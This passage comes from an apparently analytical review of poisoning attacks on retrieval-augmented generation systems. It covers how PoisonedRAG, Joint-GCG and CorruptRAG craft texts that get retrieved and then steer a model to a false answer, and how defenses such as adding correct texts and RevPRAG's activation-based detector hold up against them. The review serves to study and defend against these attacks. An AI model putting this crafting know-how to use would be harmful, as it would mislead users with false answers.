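| Form of the malicious text in the database | Complete entry | Part of a document cut into 128-token chunks |
| Questions | NQ, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO | Harry Potter, NewsQA, OCR-Bench |

Chunking is a particular problem for a text of the form S⊕I. If the cut falls between the two parts, one chunk ends with the question, and the next contains the false answer without the question that was meant to get it retrieved. The split may leave neither chunk able to meet both conditions.

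The text, a question plus a 30-word passage, is about 50 tokens long. If it sits at a random position in a long document split into 128-token chunks, a chunk boundary will fall inside it roughly 38% of the time. Even when the text stays in one chunk, more than half of that chunk is other material, which can lower the chunk's similarity to the question.

AuthChain, the attack from *One Shot Dominance*, was the strongest of the four earlier attacks with the exact wording of the question. Its ASR was 54% on the Harry Potter questions with Llama-3-8B, so PoisonedRAG's was no higher. When Hu and colleagues reworded the questions, the earlier attacks lost a further 40–50%. This seems to be a relative loss, because they also say that slight rephrasing can halve an attack's effectiveness.

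It's hard to tell how much of the weak starting point is due to chunking. PoisonedRAG does much worse with only one malicious text per question, even when that text isn't split. When Hu and colleagues varied the chunk size, some of the earlier attacks improved with larger chunks, as one would expect if splitting the texts weakened the attacks.

They also may not have tested PoisonedRAG in its usual form. They describe it as using "keyword stuffing" to improve its ranking, but the example they print doesn't begin with the question. For "Which house is now in possession of the Quaffle?", the text starts with a description of a Quidditch match. They also name PoisonedRAG as the exception among attacks that tend to repeat the question. If their version left out S, the part designed for retrieval, the results would understate the black-box attack. However, they may have left S out of only the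 printed example.

Xi and colleagues also used one malicious text per question, but found that rewording had a much smaller effect. When the system rewrote the question, PoisonedRAG's ASR fell from 39% to 35% on NQ and from 42% to 36% on MS-MARCO, and stayed about the same on HotpotQA (59% and 60%). They also tried HyDE, in which a language model writes a hypothetical answer and the system searches with that instead of the question. With HyDE, the ASR was 32% on NQ, 33% on MS-MARCO and 58% on HotpotQA.

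The difference in k may explain part of the disagreement. Xi and colleagues retrieved ten texts, so a malicious text that dropped from first place to eighth would still reach the model. Hu and colleagues' system used k = 3, so a text that dropped that far would not reach the model, and with only one malicious text, no other could take its place.

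## The two conditions together: attack results and defenses

Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 97% of the target questions in NQ, 99% in HotpotQA and 91% in MS-MARCO, using five malicious texts per question and PaLM 2 as the answering model. Zou and colleagues got similar results with seven other models, including GPT-4, with success rates of at least 88%. All eight models date from around 2023, so the rates may differ for current models.

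The black-box attack did about as well in a database of 21 million Wikipedia passages (94–100%). It did less well against Self-RAG and CRAG, two RAG designs that add checks on the retrieved texts or the answer (73–87%), and against an agent that ran its own searches (52–72%). Retrieval F1 was the same for Self-RAG and CRAG as for the basic system, so the drop must have come at generation. Retrieval may also have been worse with the agent, because it writes its own search terms, such as "Chicago Fire Season 4", while the malicious text opens with the user's full question.

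### Testing each part alone

If an attack needs both conditions, a text that meets only one of them should fail. Zou and colleagues tested this by adding S or I to the database without the other part. These are the black-box results:

| Text added | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| S⊕I (the full attack) | ASR 97%, F1 0.96 | ASR 99%, F1 1.00 | ASR 91%, F1 0.89 |
| S alone | ASR 3%, F1 1.00 | ASR 6%, F1 1.00 | ASR 2%, F1 1.00 |
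| I alone | ASR 69%, F1 0.48 | ASR 100%, F1 0.99 | ASR 57%, F1 0.36 |

In the black-box setting, S alone is the target question. The retriever returned it nearly every time, but it almost never led to the target answer. An older attack, which adds strings of random characters tuned to be retrieved for many different questions, had similar results, with an F1 of at least 0.97 and an ASR of at most 3%. Retrieval alone is clearly not enough, although this is easy to show with texts that don't contain the target answer.

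The results for I alone depend on the dataset. On NQ and MS-MARCO, leaving out S cut retrieval by half or more and lowered the ASR by about 30 points. On HotpotQA it lowered neither, because I alone was enough to meet the retrieval condition. HotpotQA's questions require combining several facts, so they tend to name specific people, places or works. A passage written to answer such a question probably repeats those names, which may be enough to get it retrieved.

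In the white-box test of I alone on NQ, F1 was 0.93, almost double the black-box figure, but the ASR was only 51%. If the passage I were the same plain text in both settings, the retriever should have found it equally often. The researchers most likely tuned I itself to the retriever, which would help retrieval but damage the passage's meaning. The HotpotQA results fit this explanation, since F1 was 0.99 in both settings but the ASR fell from 100% in the black-box setting to 71% in the white-box setting.

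These tests only partly support the paper's phrase "two necessary conditions". The failure of S alone shows that a text needs misleading content, but not that it has to produce the target answer by itself. Dahal and Xiong provide better evidence for that, since they rarely misled a model with texts that worked only in combination with a clean one. The two conditions together are still not sufficient, because a text that meets both often fails when most of the context is clean.

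### How the conditions combine

The attack success rate depends on how many malicious texts reach the model and on what the model does with them. For a fixed k, this can be written as:

**ASR = Σₘ Pr(m malicious texts are retrieved) · Pr(target answer | m malicious texts in the context)**

Here m runs from 0 to the smaller of N and k. In each product, the first probability reflects the retrieval condition and the second reflects the generation condition, but with the context the model actually receives rather than the malicious text alone.

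The results from PoisonedRAG allow a rough check of how well this works. On MS-MARCO, an F1 of 0.89 means that the retriever returned 4.45 malicious texts per question on average. The ASR was 93% with four malicious texts in the context and 99% with five. If every question got either four or five, the overall ASR would be:

0.55 × 93% + 0.45 × 99% ≈ 96%

The same average could also arise if 89% of the questions got all five malicious texts and the rest got none. Assuming the attack never succeeds without a malicious text, the ASR would then be:

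0.89 × 99% ≈ 88%

The actual figure, 91%, lies between the two. The same calculation for NQ gives 96–98%, and the actual figure was 97%.

Using only I, the part of the malicious text designed to meet the generation condition, the attack succeeded on 69% of NQ questions with an F1 of only 0.48. It could do so because that F1 means an average of 2.4 of the five texts in the context were malicious, and two are already enough for an attack success rate (ASR) of 76%.

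The check fails for the retriever Contriever-ms on MS-MARCO, where an F1 of 0.91 should give an ASR of at least 90%, but Zou and colleagues measured 83%. The formula is correct because it only splits up the questions by the number of malicious texts retrieved, so the error must come from applying the rates measured for each m in one experiment to another. Some of the gap may also be chance, since there were only 100 questions.

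### More malicious texts, or more retrieved texts

The formula also explains why the ASR goes up as N rises toward k, since more malicious texts reach the model. Once N exceeds k, the ASR levels off because the retriever returns at most k texts. Recall then falls, but only because of the same limit.

Raising k above N has the opposite effect. The retriever already returns nearly all the malicious texts, so the additional texts are clean. Zou and colleagues tested this as a defense they call knowledge expansion. With k = 50 and N = 5, about 10% of the context was malicious, yet on HotpotQA the attack still succeeded on 41% of questions in the black-box setting and 43% in the white-box setting.

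On HotpotQA, halving the malicious share of the texts from 20% to 10% lowered the attack's success rate by only 13 points, from 54% to 41%. A 41% success rate is surprisingly high if one assumes the model gives the answer that most of the texts support.

There are a few possible reasons. The extra clean texts rank lower in the search results, so most of them probably don't answer the question and dilute the malicious texts without contradicting them. The five malicious texts also give the same false answer, which may make it look well supported. And substring matching may have inflated the 41%.

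Generating each answer also takes more computation when more texts are retrieved, and the attacker can respond with more malicious texts. Zou and colleagues found that the ASR at k = 50 rose again as N increased.

### Optimizing for both conditions at once

PoisonedRAG makes I first and then S, without going back to I by default. An attacker might do better by working on both conditions together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Joint-GCG*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tried this with a single loss function, which the attacker tries to make as small as possible:

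**L = (1 − α) · 𝕀[P is retrieved] · L_gen + α · L_ret**

- L_ret is the negative cosine similarity between the malicious text P and the question, so it falls as they become more similar.
- L_gen is the negative log-probability that the model gives the target answer. It falls as the target answer becomes more likely.
- The indicator 𝕀[P is retrieved] makes generation count only when P is among the top k.
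- α is a weight between 0 and 1 that shifts effort between retrieval and generation.

The weight α depends on how far P leads the best clean text, measured in average gaps between neighboring texts in the top k. If they are level, α is 0.5. If P leads by two average gaps, α falls to about 0.12 and the attack works mostly on generation. If P trails by two, α rises to about 0.88.

L_gen measures the probability of the target answer given the texts the system retrieves, whereas PoisonedRAG's generation condition checks the malicious text alone. L_gen therefore lets the attack adapt to the clean texts it competes with.

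Combining the two losses takes some work because the retriever and the language model have different vocabularies and tokenize text differently. Wang and colleagues translate the retriever's gradients into the language model's vocabulary, then align the two sets of tokens character by character. The attack repeatedly tries token replacements in a 32-token string and keeps the one with the lowest joint loss.

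They tested the attack on the same three datasets as PoisonedRAG, with Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B as the answering models, typically adding one malicious text per question. Its success rate was 5% higher on average than that of earlier methods, and at most 25% higher. The comparison included LIAR, which optimizes for the retriever and the language model in turn, and a gradient-based version of PoisonedRAG.

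An average gain of 5% suggests that the attacker loses fairly little by handling the conditions separately. To get that gain, the attacker also needs the parameters of both the retriever and the language model, and has to see which texts the system retrieves. Wang and colleagues show that the attacker can get around these requirements by using a synthetic set of documents in place of the real search results, and by optimizing the text on one model to attack another, which succeeded up to 57% of the time.

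### Adding correct texts

A defender can make both conditions harder to meet by adding more texts that give the right answer. These compete with the malicious texts for places in the top k, and those that are retrieved contradict the false answer.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks this way. They took five question-answering datasets and made two larger versions of each database, with a medium or a large number of extra texts containing the correct answer. These are the results for black-box PoisonedRAG and for CorruptRAG-AK, one of the two versions of CorruptRAG:

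| Dataset and attack | Original database | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, PoisonedRAG | ASR 62%, F1 0.96 | ASR 11%, F1 0.48 | ASR 3%, F1 0.19 |
| NQ, CorruptRAG-AK | ASR 88%, F1 0.95 | ASR 50%, F1 0.40 | ASR 20%, F1 0.17 |
| HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG | ASR 81%, F1 1.00 | ASR 20%, F1 0.50 | ASR 5%, F1 0.18 |
| HotpotQA, CorruptRAG-AK | ASR 99%, F1 1.00 | ASR 47%, F1 0.36 | ASR 12%, F1 0.13 |
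| MS-MARCO, PoisonedRAG | ASR 81%, F1 0.93 | ASR 30%, F1 0.57 | ASR 8%, F1 0.27 |
| MS-MARCO, CorruptRAG-AK | ASR 96%, F1 0.95 | ASR 66%, F1 0.69 | ASR 44%, F1 0.48 |

PoisonedRAG's attack success rate on NQ starts at 62% here, compared with 97% in its own paper. Scoring may explain part of the difference, since GPT-4o-mini judged the answers here, while the original paper used substring matching.

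Worse retrieval explains only some of the drop in ASR after the database was expanded. On the medium version of NQ, PoisonedRAG had a retrieval F1 of 0.48 and an ASR of 11%. In Zou and colleagues' test, the text I alone had the same F1 but an ASR of 69%. The scoring and the lower starting point account for some of this gap, but the clean texts in the context probably matter more. Many of those from the original database are only on the same subject as the question, while many from the expanded one state the right answer.

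CorruptRAG-AK supports this reading. On the medium versions of NQ and HotpotQA, the retriever found its texts less often than PoisonedRAG's, yet its ASR was more than twice as high. CorruptRAG's texts give the model reasons to reject the correct answer, so they lose less when that answer is also in the context. (The benchmark's summary credits the other version, CorruptRAG-AS, with holding up well, but that version fell to 14% on the medium NQ database and 0% on the large one.)

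Adding correct texts is a limited defense because a defender, unlike the researchers, usually won't know the target questions and their answers. Popular facts may already have this protection, because many documents repeat them. But an obscure or recently changed fact may appear in only one or two clean texts, and users most need retrieval for questions about such facts.

### Detecting malicious texts and poisoned answers

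Other defenses try to detect the attack. Zou and colleagues' simplest attempt, deleting duplicate texts, had no effect because GPT-4 had worded every passage differently. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* proposes FilterRAG, a defense designed specifically against PoisonedRAG. It looks for properties that distinguish malicious texts from clean ones so that the system can discard the malicious ones.

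Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, look at the answering model instead of the texts. Their method lets the attack meet both conditions and then tries to tell from the model's activations, its internal numerical states, that the answer is poisoned. It works as follows:

1. The defender runs attacks on their own system and records the activations at the last token of the input, across all layers of the model. They do the same for correct answers based on clean texts.
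2. They train a small neural network to place activations of the same kind close together and activations of different kinds far apart.
3. For each new answer, the network finds the most similar example in a labeled reference set (100 examples by default) and gives the answer the same label.

On NQ, RevPRAG caught 98–99% of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.6–1.9% of the correct ones. The results were similar across five models, from GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) to Llama2-13B. The defender needs access to the model's activations, so the method is better suited to operators who run their own model than to those who use a closed one through an API.

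Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose users ask a million questions and attackers target 100 of those questions. A detector that catches 98% of poisoned answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise 98 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

The real false alarm rate could also be higher, because Tan and colleagues measured it only on correct answers. RAG systems sometimes give wrong answers without an attack, and a wrong answer based on a misleading clean text might produce activations much like those of a poisoned answer.

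It is also unclear how well the detector would handle a different attack. Tan and colleagues used three methods to create malicious texts, but PoisonedRAG was the default. The detector may partly be recognizing how those texts are built, such as by their prefixes, rather than signs that the model has been misled. Tan and colleagues suggest retraining the detector as new attacks appear, which helps only once the defender has examples of them.

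In their benchmark, Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested seven defenses and found that those that try to detect malicious texts made almost no difference to most attacks. Defenses that change the prompt or the retrieval procedure worked against attacks that make the system refuse to answer, but gave little protection against attacks with a chosen target answer, such as PoisonedRAG. Methods that combine detection with other changes did best, but stopped only some of the attacks.

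Letting a RAG system decide for each question whether to search was more effective. Attack success fell sharply, because a malicious text can't affect the answer if the system doesn't search. Attacks also succeeded less often in conversations with several turns. Agents and systems that handle images remained vulnerable.

Stronger language models didn't solve the problem either. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that the state-of-the-art models they tested in 2025 were still highly vulnerable to malicious texts in their context. Newer models may do better on facts they learned in training, such as who ran OpenAI in 2024. But operators use RAG to supply facts the model didn't learn in training, and RAG would be much less useful if the model discounted every unfamiliar claim.

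Better instruction-following may even help some attackers. In the benchmark, injected instructions outperformed PoisonedRAG on all five original datasets (94% to 62% on NQ, for example), whereas PoisonedRAG did better in Zou and colleagues' comparison.
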